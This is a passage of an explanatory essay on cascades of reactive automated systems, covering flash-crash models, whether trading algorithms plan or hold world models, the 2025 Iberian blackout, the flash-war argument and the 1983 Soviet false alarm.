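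These models show that the loops are sufficient to cause a crash, but are much weaker evidence that they caused the real one. The modellers used evidence from 6 May 2010 to write rules that make traders tend to withdraw, so the simulations are not independent evidence that real traders withdrew for that reason. Paulin and colleagues also had no data on how often the real seller placed orders, and chose an interval of ten seconds partly because it reliably produced a crash. The simulated crash usually came within about two minutes, whereas real buyers absorbed the selling for about nine. The simulated seller uses only market orders, unlike the fund's program. And since the simulated traders have almost no memory, the model does not reproduce the long period of volatility that followed the real crash.

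Simulated markets with several kinds of trader can also crash. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), slower traders act at regular times and can switch strategies, while high-frequency traders act when the price has moved enough. Crashes occurred when the fast traders all sold at once and left a wide gap between the best buying and selling prices. When the fast traders cancelled orders more often, crashes became more frequent but ended sooner, so a rule against rapid cancellation would have mixed effects. The simulation by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin suggests that the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower traders who trade on what they think an asset is worth.

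### Why testing one program at a time misses the danger

Suppose eleven firms each use a program that sells 100 contracts for every dollar the price falls, and λ is 0.001 as before. One firm tests its program on a recording of past prices. The program sells as intended and the firm finds nothing wrong, because the program's sales do not push the recorded prices down any further.

A more careful firm includes its own price impact in its test. It finds that *g* is 0.1 and that a first sale of 1,000 contracts grows to only 1,111, which seems safe. All eleven firms could run this test and get the same result. But when their programs trade in the same market, *k* is 1,100 and *g* is 1.1. With nine firms, *g* would be 0.9 and the fall would be large but limited. Adding two more firms with programs no different from the others produces a fall with no natural end.

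To find this out in advance, a firm would have to know its competitors' rules, which firms keep secret. Even researchers with detailed records of the Flash Crash lacked the specifications of the programs involved, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin note. Competitors' rules can also change after the test, and price impact may be much lower on the day of the test than in a crisis.

Similar rules raise the risk because their effects add up. In the model of Paulin and colleagues, two large sellers with the same rule have exactly the same effect as one that places orders twice as often. If six of the eleven firms sold when the price fell and the other five each bought the same amount, *k* would be only 100 and the market would be stable. Selling is also less dangerous when firms start at different prices or times, because new buyers have time to arrive.

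But similarity is not always harmful. In the simulations with borrowed money, widespread failure was usually more likely when funds owned many of the same assets, but when funds had borrowed heavily, more overlap sometimes made the system safer. The funds' largest holdings tended to be in the same few assets. The crashes that did not spread had begun in assets that attracted little money, though many crashes that began in such assets still led to widespread failure. The danger arises when programs respond to the same event by pushing the price in the same direction, and shared assets are only one way this can happen.

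Making each program better at its own job may not prevent crashes either. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) is a mathematical study of traders who each act on their own preferences, beliefs and observations. In the model, brief crashes can still occur when the traders' beliefs are uncertain, and the traders may not know that one is coming even just before it starts.

### Do fast traders usually calm prices?

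There is good evidence that high-frequency traders often steady the market, so it may seem wrong to give them a part in these loops. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found little evidence that these traders caused extreme price movements, and found that they usually softened such movements in single shares.

The exception was when several shares moved sharply at once, as they did in the Flash Crash. This is probably because a firm that buys one falling share can protect itself by selling something similar. If everything is falling, that protection becomes expensive or unavailable, and a firm with little capacity for risk has to stop buying or start selling.

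So traders can reduce volatility on most days and still contribute to rare crashes. Their normal activity keeps λ low, which makes the market seem able to absorb large orders. If they withdraw when volatility rises, λ jumps, and an order that would have been harmless the day before may start a chain of sales. We can learn little about this from average behaviour, because most of the data comes from times when traders did not withdraw.

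The answer also depends on the period over which we measure. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders tended to buy during a price rise and for a few seconds after it, but tended to sell by about ten seconds after it. They could therefore add to a price movement at first and dampen it soon afterwards. In a market that falls 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds, the dampening could come too late to prevent much of the fall.

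Researchers disagree about whether high-frequency traders worsen very short crashes, even in single shares. In *HFTs and Flash Events*, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010. They describe the traders' behaviour as ambiguous overall, but when measured by the balance between buying and selling, these traders significantly worsened extreme price movements lasting a second and a half. This contradicts the result of Brogaard and colleagues.

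Veryzhenko and Oriol's *Post Flash Crash Recovery* describes some simulations in which adding high-frequency traders makes a crash more likely, and others that reach different conclusions. The real-world data in both studies of Nasdaq shares ends by 2010, before exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares, so it may not show how high-frequency traders would behave in a crash today.

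## Did the trading programs really lack plans and world models?

The programs we know most about from these crashes did not plan. Stop-loss orders, Knight's router and the mutual fund's volume rule all acted on recent data without comparing possible futures. Other common trading programs are harder to classify because they follow formulas that someone derived by modelling the market and calculating the best response to it. For those programs, the answer depends on whether planning still counts if a person did it beforehand.

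### Two tests for planning

Carlsmith's "close enough" standard suggests one test. We assume that a program is planning towards some objective, use that assumption to predict what it will do in unusual circumstances, and see whether the predictions come true.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different test. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In its main example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese, which is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe got wider.

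The rule itself has to change, not just its output. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but it follows the same rule throughout. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will turn the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent.

The two tests can disagree. According to Kenton and colleagues, most policies trained by trial and error also fail their test once training ends, because they can no longer change. MuZero would seem to fail too, since its model of the game is fixed after training. But Carlsmith counts MuZero as a planner and does not require a planner to keep learning while it operates.

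Much of this disagreement disappears if we ask what the program would do if it had correct information about the effects of its actions. Kenton and colleagues also require the agent to be aware of the change. If the rules of chess changed and an engineer gave MuZero an accurate model of the new rules, the same search would choose different moves. A thermostat has no way to use such information. This version of the test is more useful for trading programs because most of them do not learn as they trade.

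### Stop-loss orders, Knight's router and the volume seller

A stop-loss order has neither a plan nor a world model. An order to sell 30 shares at 99.50 will trigger at that price even if the sale is certain to start a crash. The investor may have thought hard about the price, but the order doesn't include any of that reasoning.

Knight's router is an even clearer case. If it was planning to buy 1,000 shares for a customer, we would expect it to stop at 1,000, but it kept buying for 45 minutes. A working counter would have stopped it, but only by comparing a reading with a target, as a thermostat does. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router in response to the router's own abnormal activity, so no outside safeguard made up for the lack of a working counter. The router did choose where to send orders based on how many shares were available, which may have involved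 comparing options, but this affected where it bought shares, not how many it bought in total.

The mutual fund's 2010 program split up a large order and adjusted its pace to the market, which makes it look more sophisticated, but its central rule only multiplied the last minute's volume by 9 per cent. If each contract sold had lowered the price by ten times as much as usual, a planner who knew this would have sold more slowly or in a different market. The rule would have given the same answer, because it contains no term for the effect of a sale on the price. The program also fails the prediction test, since someone planning to sell 75,000 contracts at a good price would not sell thousands per minute into an almost empty order book.

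The program used both limit orders and market orders, and the public accounts do not explain how it chose between them. It could have used a short forecast, such as whether a buyer was likely to arrive in the next few seconds. But such a forecast would have affected individual orders, while the 9 per cent rule still set the target for the whole sale.

### A selling schedule based on a model

Many execution algorithms do account for how their own orders affect the price. The classic design comes from Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*. Selling shares quickly pushes the price down, so the seller gets less for them. Selling more slowly reduces this effect but gives the price more time to fall for unrelated reasons. Almgren and Chriss calculate the best compromise between the two.

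Suppose someone has *X* shares to sell in *N* equal periods. Let nₖ be the number of shares sold in period *k* and xₖ the number left afterwards. In a simple version of the model, selling *n* shares in a period lowers the price received for them by ηn, and the market price also moves at random with a standard deviation of σ per period. The expected cost *E* and its variance *V* are then

E = η Σ nₖ²  and  V = σ² Σ xₖ².

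(Almgren and Chriss also allow sales to have a lasting effect on the price. If that effect is proportional to the number of shares sold, it adds a fixed cost that no schedule can avoid and makes a small correction to η.)

The seller chooses the schedule that makes E + RV as small as possible, where *R* measures how much the seller dislikes risk. Setting the derivative with respect to each xₖ to zero gives

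xₖ₋₁ − 2xₖ + xₖ₊₁ = (Rσ²/η) xₖ,

and the solution that starts at *X* and ends at zero is

xₖ = X sinh(κ(N − k)) / sinh(κN), where 2(cosh κ − 1) = Rσ²/η.

Here sinh z, the hyperbolic sine, is half of eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ, and cosh z, the hyperbolic cosine, is half of eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ. The seller's holding falls steeply at first and then more gently. A higher κ means selling more at the start, so greater volatility or a stronger dislike of risk speeds up the sale, and a greater price impact slows it down.

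Suppose the seller has 2,100 shares and four periods. Selling 1,000 shares in a period costs 10 cents a share, the price typically moves by 10 cents per period, and *R* is 0.01, so Rσ²/η equals 1.

| Schedule | Shares sold in each period | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost | E + RV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts | 525, 525, 525, 525 | $110 | $196 | 496 |
| Calculated schedule | 1,300, 500, 200, 100 | $199 | $86 | 273 |
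| All at once | 2,100, 0, 0, 0 | $441 | $0 | 441 |

Equal parts would be best for a seller who did not mind risk at all.

Software that does this calculation meets both parts of Carlsmith's definition. It represents how sales affect the price and uses this to choose the best-scoring schedule. The model is very crude, with one number for price impact and one for volatility. However, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose, and these two numbers do that on an ordinary day. The software also passes the adaptation test. If η doubles, it schedules sales of 1,062, 544, 296 and 198 shares instead.

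The software uses a formula that picks the same schedule an exhaustive search would, for any values of η, σ and *R*. We can therefore predict its output perfectly by describing it as planning, though this may seem odd because it never searches through schedules.

Once trading starts, only a list of four numbers remains. Almgren and Chriss show that, under their assumptions, the seller could not do better by revising the list midway. They assume that price changes are independent, so a fall in one period does not help predict the change in the next. A program that only reads from the list will sell 500 shares in the second period whether the price has fallen by a cent or by half.

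### Does planning in advance count?

One could argue that every trading program is a planner if we include the people who made it. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about thermostats. If the designers had known that the device would control a cooler, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat passes the test when its design process is included. Kenton and colleagues add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

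This is a good reason to look at a program's origins when we want to know what it is for, but it's a bad way to apply the planning criterion. Stop-loss orders and thermostats would count as planners, although Carlsmith explicitly excludes thermostats, and the criterion would no longer separate planners from other machines that people designed for a purpose. In practice, too, the designers can adapt only if they are present and have time to act, and the last part of the fall in 2010 took about 15 seconds.

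But planning before trading begins can count if the program itself does it. Someone who plans a trip on Monday and travels on Friday has still carried out a plan. If an execution algorithm receives an order, estimates η and σ from recent data, calculates a schedule and follows it, it is a planner, though a very limited one. If a trader does the same calculation on a spreadsheet and types in the four numbers, the trader is the planner and the program only carries out instructions, even though the sales are identical.

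Bertsimas and Lo, in *Optimal Control of Execution Costs*, describe a design that falls between these. Their calculation produces a rule that gives the best trade for each possible state of the market, not just a list of trades. The finished rule runs as a reactive policy. It will act much as a planner would in all the conditions the calculation covered, so the prediction test may classify it as a planner until other conditions arise. The adaptation test separates the two more clearly, because someone has to calculate a new rule if price impact rises to a level the calculation did not allow for.

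### High-frequency market makers

Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published a well-known model of market making in 2008. In their model, the middle price *s* moves at random with volatility σ. The market maker posts one price for buying and one for selling, and the further a quote is from *s*, the less often anyone accepts it. A number *k* measures how quickly the chance of a trade drops with distance. The market maker wants to be as well off as possible at the end of the day, time *T*, but dislikes risk to a degree γ. If it holds *q* units of stock at time *t*, it should centre its quotes on

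r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

and set the gap between its buying and selling prices to

γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k).

The first formula lowers both quotes when the firm owns stock, which makes the firm more likely to sell and less likely to buy. The second widens the gap between the quotes when the market is volatile. The table shows quotes for a middle price of $100, with γ = 0.1, k = 10 and one unit of time left.

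| Units held (q) | Volatility (σ) | Buys at | Sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $99.85 | $100.15 |
| 1 | 1 | $99.75 | $100.05 |
| 0 | 2 | $99.70 | $100.30 |
| 1 | 2 | $99.30 | $99.90 |

In the last row, the market maker offers to sell below the middle price and will buy only at a much lower price. This is the prudent behaviour that feeds the liquidity loop in a falling market.

A program that evaluates these formulas with fixed values of γ and *k* is reactive in form, since it computes two quotes directly from the current price, holding, volatility and time. Avellaneda and Stoikov did the looking ahead when they derived the formulas. If the program keeps estimating *k* from recent trades, it is closer to a planner. If *k* falls to 5, traders have become more willing to accept distant quotes. With σ at 1, the best gap then rises from 30 cents to 50, and the program will widen its quotes.

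Even then, the program's model leaves out the feedback that produces a crash. In the Avellaneda–Stoikov model, the middle price moves independently of the market maker. The program represents how its quotes lead to trades, but not how its trades push down the price or make other firms leave. So it can plan competently for its owner without taking those effects into account.

We do not know whether the high-frequency traders of 2010 used anything like this, because firms keep their code secret. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 accounts kept their holdings small and hardly changed their pattern of trading during the fall. A program using the model to manage its inventory could trade this way, but so could one with a simple rule to sell whenever its holding exceeds some limit.

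### Arbitrage programs

The simplest arbitrage program trades whenever the gap between two linked prices exceeds a set amount. Its programmer expected the gap to close, but the program itself makes no forecast and will keep trading even if the link between the two markets breaks.

A better version could estimate its chance, *p*, of completing both halves of the trade. Suppose the gap is worth 10 cents, but a half-finished trade loses 40 cents on average. Trading is then worthwhile when 10p is greater than 40(1 − p), or when *p* is above 80 per cent. This program compares the probable results of trading and of doing nothing. Carlsmith allows a system to plan for a single action, so the program barely qualifies.

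A program making this comparison would probably have withdrawn during the Flash Crash, as many arbitrageurs seem to have done. But a program with a fixed limit on volatility would probably have withdrawn too, as would a nervous person who could switch their program off.

### Planning that the design does not reveal

The programs discussed so far all follow rules that a person with access to the code could read. It is much harder to tell what a trained neural network is doing. Researchers call a network model-free if its designers did not build in a model of its environment or a search procedure, but such a network might still be able to plan.

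Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a counterexample in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, so thinking ahead helps. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the results.

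They first trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity. For each square, the classifiers could predict whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced whole routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to replace routes that would not work. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

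Such patterns could have been a by-product of the network's decisions, so Bush and colleagues also altered these patterns. In puzzles they built with a short route and a long one, they changed the network's internal activity to represent the long route. When they did this in the network's last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent when they made random changes of similar size. For routes along which the player pushed a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. This is strong evidence that the network acted on its plans. They also found signs of planning in a few related cases, but whether networks will learn to plan regardless of their type or the setting remains an open question.

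Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. In the proof, they show how to recover the model by giving the agent choices and watching what it does.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30 per cent of the time. We ask an agent to press it ten times and let it choose its goal beforehand: either the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. When *k* is 2, "more than 2" is the better choice, with a 62 per cent chance of success. When *k* is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65 per cent chance. The point at which a competent agent switches tells us that the probability is roughly 0.3, and we never had to look inside the agent. If *P* is the true probability, the error in the recovered value is at most

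√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where *n* is the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best. If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of up to 201.

Richens and colleagues also prove that short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even if its behaviour reveals nothing about these probabilities, so it does not need a world model.

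The main theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and that the probabilities never change, neither of which is true of a market. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the first assumption and extends the result to agents that act partly at random and agents that can handle a smaller range of goals. But the theorem still applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals. A stop-loss order could only sell at its chosen price, and the volume rule of 2010 accepted little more than an amount and a percentage. So these results give no reason to suspect that the simple programs contained hidden world models. A hidden model would not by itself make a program a planner either, since Richens and colleagues prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

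The results matter more for trading programs based on trained networks. A firm cannot show that such a program is reactive by pointing out that nobody built a planner into it.

### Which of the programs planned?

| Program | Does it represent the effects of its own orders? | Does it compare options? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-loss order | No | No | Reactive |
| Knight's faulty loop | No | No | Reactive |
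| Volume seller of 2010 | Not in its main rule | Not in its main rule | Reactive |
| Arbitrage program | Only in better versions | Only in better versions | Usually reactive, at most a one-step planner |
| High-frequency market maker | Often the chance of a trade, less often the effect on prices | Depends on the design | Unknown for the firms of 2010 |
| Scheduled execution algorithm | Yes, if it calculates its own schedule | Yes, before trading | A limited planner if it calculates its own schedule, otherwise reactive |

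The unknown entry matters because high-frequency traders did much of the trading in the Flash Crash. If their programs planned, the crash involved both planners and reactive programs, and we cannot attribute all of it to a lack of planning. But planning was probably not necessary for the crash, since Paulin and colleagues produced a similar one among simulated traders that made no forecasts.

The planners in the table are also very limited. Carlsmith describes similarity to human planning as a matter of degree, depending on how sophisticated and flexible a system's models and plans are. He gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example of a planner without strategic awareness, because it models only the board. An execution algorithm similarly models only prices and volumes.

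### Would a planner have stopped selling in 2010?

A planner in place of the fund's program would probably have avoided most of the damage by choosing at the start to sell more slowly. The fund had earlier made a sale at least as large, but much more slowly, without causing a crash.

It is less clear that a planner would have stopped once the crash had begun, because a fall in the price is not always a reason to wait. In *Optimal basket liquidation with finite time horizon for CARA investors*, Schied and Schöneborn (2008) consider a seller whose dislike of risk does not depend on their wealth. They find that this seller's best strategy is a fixed schedule, even when the seller is free to react to the market. The money already lost is gone, and in their model the fall does not help predict what will happen next.

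A change in market conditions is a better reason to adjust the plan, but it can favor selling either faster or slower. In the earlier example, the seller starts by selling 1,300 of 2,100 shares. Suppose a crash makes the price five times as volatile and increases the price impact of each sale.

| Price impact compared with normal | Rσ²/η | Shares sold in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 1,608 |
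| 100 times | 0.25 | 862 |

In the first case the planner sells faster because the danger of waiting has grown more than the cost of selling. In the second it sells more slowly but does not stop, because it still has to finish in four periods and conditions never improve in its model.

To stop altogether, the planner would need a model in which buyers might come back. Suppose that waiting gains three dollars a share if they do and loses five if they do not. If *p* is the chance that they return, waiting makes money on average when 3p is greater than 5(1 − p), which means *p* must be above 62.5 per cent. Prices began to recover within minutes, so waiting was clearly right in hindsight, but nobody knew this at 2:45. Some people who were thinking ahead that afternoon feared a disaster they had not yet heard about, and a planner with the same fear might have sold everything it could.

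The best selling pace depends on the trader's objective. *Optimal Adaptive Execution*, by Lorenz and Almgren, derives strategies that speed up when the price moves in the trader's favour, using part of the gain to reduce risk. A seller using one would sell faster in a recovery than in a fall. The fund's program also sold faster in the recovery, but because it was following volume. If trading had been heaviest during the fall and light afterwards, the program would have sold faster during the fall. Someone who saw only its pace that day might still mistake it for a planner of this kind.

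A planner would also have had to notice in time that the market had changed. Almgren and Chriss admit that any schedule is vulnerable to events the seller did not anticipate, and they recommend watching the market and reacting swiftly. Before 2:41, buyers were still absorbing the fund's sales, so an estimate of price impact based on recent data would have been low. Four minutes later the order book was nearly empty. A program that updated its estimates once a minute could have slowed down during those minutes, but it might well have missed the final 15 seconds of the fall.

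## Could a cascade of reactive systems be catastrophic outside finance?

A cascade of reactive systems can kill people, as the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal did, but no known cascade has come close to threatening humanity. The harm a cascade could do depends on what the systems control and whether anyone can stop them. Exchanges can pause trading and cancel trades, but operators can't pause an electricity grid, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch.

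### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated. Their findings, summarised in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describe it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage, meaning voltage that is too high. (ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators.)

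Some equipment on a power grid repeatedly takes in energy and gives it back as the current alternates, an exchange engineers call reactive power. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers it. Because high voltage can damage machinery, power plants have overvoltage relays, which disconnect a plant when the voltage passes a set level. A relay is a reactive policy, much like a stop-loss order.

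If a relay disconnects a plant that was absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises at other plants, and their relays may disconnect them too. Albustami and Taha call this an overvoltage cascade in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025). It works like the price loop in a falling market, except that each response raises the voltage instead of lowering a price.

In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the European grid in two episodes. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by connecting more lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. These measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, but the voltage stayed within the permitted range.

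Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). These plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha write the relationship as

ΔQ = κΔP, where κ = tan(arccos(power factor)).

Here ΔP is the change in output and ΔQ is the change in reactive power. With a power factor of 0.98, κ is about 0.203, so a 500 MW cut in output removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption while the voltage was already rising. The relays then began to operate.

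| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A relay disconnects a transformer near Granada that was delivering 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
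| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses |

The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars, so its loss changed the reactive balance more than the whole 500 MW cut did. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that Spain had lost about 2,500 MW of generation by 12:33:18. That was only about a tenth of national demand, but each loss had made the next more likely.

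The grid's last automatic defence was load shedding, which cuts off some customers when generation falls short of demand. It activated in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because the lines carry less power and the customers' equipment no longer absorbs reactive power.

### How far automatic responses explain the blackout

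The relays explain why the grid collapsed within 27 seconds of the first disconnection. They do not explain why it was so vulnerable.

Part of the problem was too little automation. Spain's grid has shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the earlier swings, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the capacity was connected. The expert panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and that only equipment that adjusts voltage automatically could have helped.

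Spain had also left its grid little room for error by allowing up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, close to the level at which relays disconnect plants. Portugal's limit was 420. Some conventional power stations did not control their reactive power as the rules required. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections also did not comply with the requirements. Some relays disconnected plants instantly, based on voltage measured away from the point where the plant joins the grid. The blackout was therefore an interaction failure made worse by faults in individual plants.

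The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed an accumulation of circumstances far beyond the N-1 standard, under which a grid must survive the loss of any single component. The operator had its own conduct to defend, but its description shows a weakness in the standard. A grid can pass a check for the loss of each component and still fail if one loss automatically causes others, just as a trading program can pass a test in isolation and still contribute to a crash.

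Albustami and Taha propose a check that includes the relays' responses to one another. In simulations, including a 2,000-node grid built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that set off further disconnections, and did so before the relays' time ran out. That suggests operators could detect such a danger in advance if they had good data. On 28 April the companies running Spain's local networks could not see the output of solar installations below 1 MW, many of which also disconnected.

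### Harm and recovery

The first high-voltage line from France was working again by 12:44, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Some Spanish hydroelectric plants could restart without outside power. Portugal's two plants with this ability failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, Spanish time. Engineers finished restoring the transmission grid in Portugal at 00:22 and in Spain at about 04:00. By 07:00, the grid was again meeting 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). Such a quick recovery suggests that most equipment had escaped serious damage, which the relays are designed to prevent.

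Officials reported eight deaths, four of them linked to fires or to fumes from improvised heating, lighting or power, but the full toll may be higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths in Spain and Portugal with the number expected from earlier years. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95 per cent interval from 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain, but its interval included zero.

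Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess deaths in Spain over the whole week either. The blackout may have hastened the deaths of some very frail people by only a few days, or the later days may have added random variation that hid a real increase.

### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has drawn a military lesson from flash crashes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked whether there could be a "flash war", in which automated systems interact so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. He said there is no good answer to how to end a war fought at superhuman speed.

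The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Opposing armed forces use systems that can attack without a person's approval, or with approval that is only a formality.
2. Each side's systems respond to the other's actions by attacking more.
3. The exchange moves too fast for people to understand and stop it.
4. Nobody has the authority or the means to stop both sides.
5. By the time people regain control, the damage is very great, or the two countries are committed to a war that neither chose.

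The first step is partly true already. For example, warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. But the argument depends on automatic retaliation, and a gun that only shoots down missiles does not strike back at whoever launched them. It could lower the risk of escalation by limiting the damage.

Escalation then depends on how many counterattacks each attack provokes on average. As with sales in the price loop, the exchange dies out if that average is below one and grows until the weapons run out if it is above one. No one knows what the average would be for real systems facing each other. Their designers would try to keep it low, but neither side can test its systems against the enemy's actual rules.

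The claim about speed fits some weapons better than others. Software can attack a computer network in a fraction of a second, but an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Automation can shorten the decision to launch, but not the flight. Even so, people could lose control quickly if the systems make many launch decisions before the first missile lands.

A war would differ from a market crash mainly because no common authority could stop all sides. In 2010 one exchange could pause all trading in the E-mini. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which also starts from the Flash Crash, argues that keeping a person in the decision loop may only delay escalation unless something can halt it on all sides. One government can switch off its own weapons, but doing so during an attack might leave it defenceless.

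The last step has the least evidence, because no documented war has started this way. Automated drones or ships could exchange fire briefly and stop when they ran out of ammunition. Leaders might then decide that it had been an accident, or they might retaliate deliberately. If they retaliated, the war that followed could be terrible, but people would have chosen to continue it, so a cascade of reactive systems would explain only how it began.

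### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

The best-known failure of an automatic warning system took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when computers reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that relations between the two countries were tense, partly because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

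Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* gives a probable technical explanation of the false alarm. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the American missile fields and a Soviet satellite could line up so that clouds reflected far more sunlight than usual towards the satellite, which its sensors registered as the heat of a launch. The Soviet Union apparently changed its satellite arrangements the next year, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

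Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. He was predicting what an attacker would do, which the warning system could not do. But a simple rule requiring radar confirmation would have led to the same conclusion, so planning was not the only possible protection.

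The evidence does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though this is often said. Several levels of command stood above him, and officers there might also have recognised the error. According to Chatham House, a different report from him could have led to a preliminary command, which would have prepared the system to carry out a launch order. Someone would still have had to give that order. The danger was still real, because the Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice, as Podvig (2025) describes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*.

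The 1983 incident supports only part of the flash war argument. It shows that a warning system can report an attack that isn't happening. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) lists declassified documents which record that false alarms had also put US forces on alert in 1979 and 1980. But no American system was responding to the Soviet one, so there was no loop between them, and people had some minutes to think.

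### Human control of nuclear launch

The strongest objection to the idea that a nuclear flash war could happen is that governments say they will not let machines decide to launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep people in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

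If governments keep these promises, two automatic launch systems cannot set each other off. But the promises are hard for other countries to verify, and a person can make the final decision without much judgement. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that commanders under time pressure may increasingly defer to a machine's assessment. Petrov did not defer, but his system was new and unreliable, and other officers might be less sceptical of one that had been right for years.

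The statements also leave room for automatic conventional weapons. These could start a crisis in which leaders then order a nuclear attack themselves.

### When could a reactive cascade do irreversible harm?

Irreversible harm is much more likely when the systems control dangerous or vital equipment, are tightly coupled (one system's response quickly changes what the others respond to), act faster than people can intervene, and cannot be paused safely. The last column of the table is hypothetical.

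| Condition | Flash Crash | Iberian blackout | 1983 alarm | Two automatic nuclear launch systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or vital equipment | No | Yes, the power supply | Only through human decisions | Yes |
| Tight coupling | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Too fast for people | Yes, in the final seconds | Yes, in the final 38 seconds | No | Probably, for launch decisions |
| No safe pause | No, the exchange paused trading | Yes | No, officers could wait for radar | Yes, once missiles are in flight |

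Speed is not strictly necessary, because a slow cascade can also do lasting damage if nobody has the means to stop it. The four conditions also don't determine how much harm a cascade does. The Iberian blackout met all of them and people died, but the grid was working again within a day. Relays disconnected equipment before it was badly damaged, and France and Morocco could still send power. A cascade that destroyed large transformers across a continent could leave people without electricity for much longer, with less help available from outside.

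### Disaster and existential catastrophe

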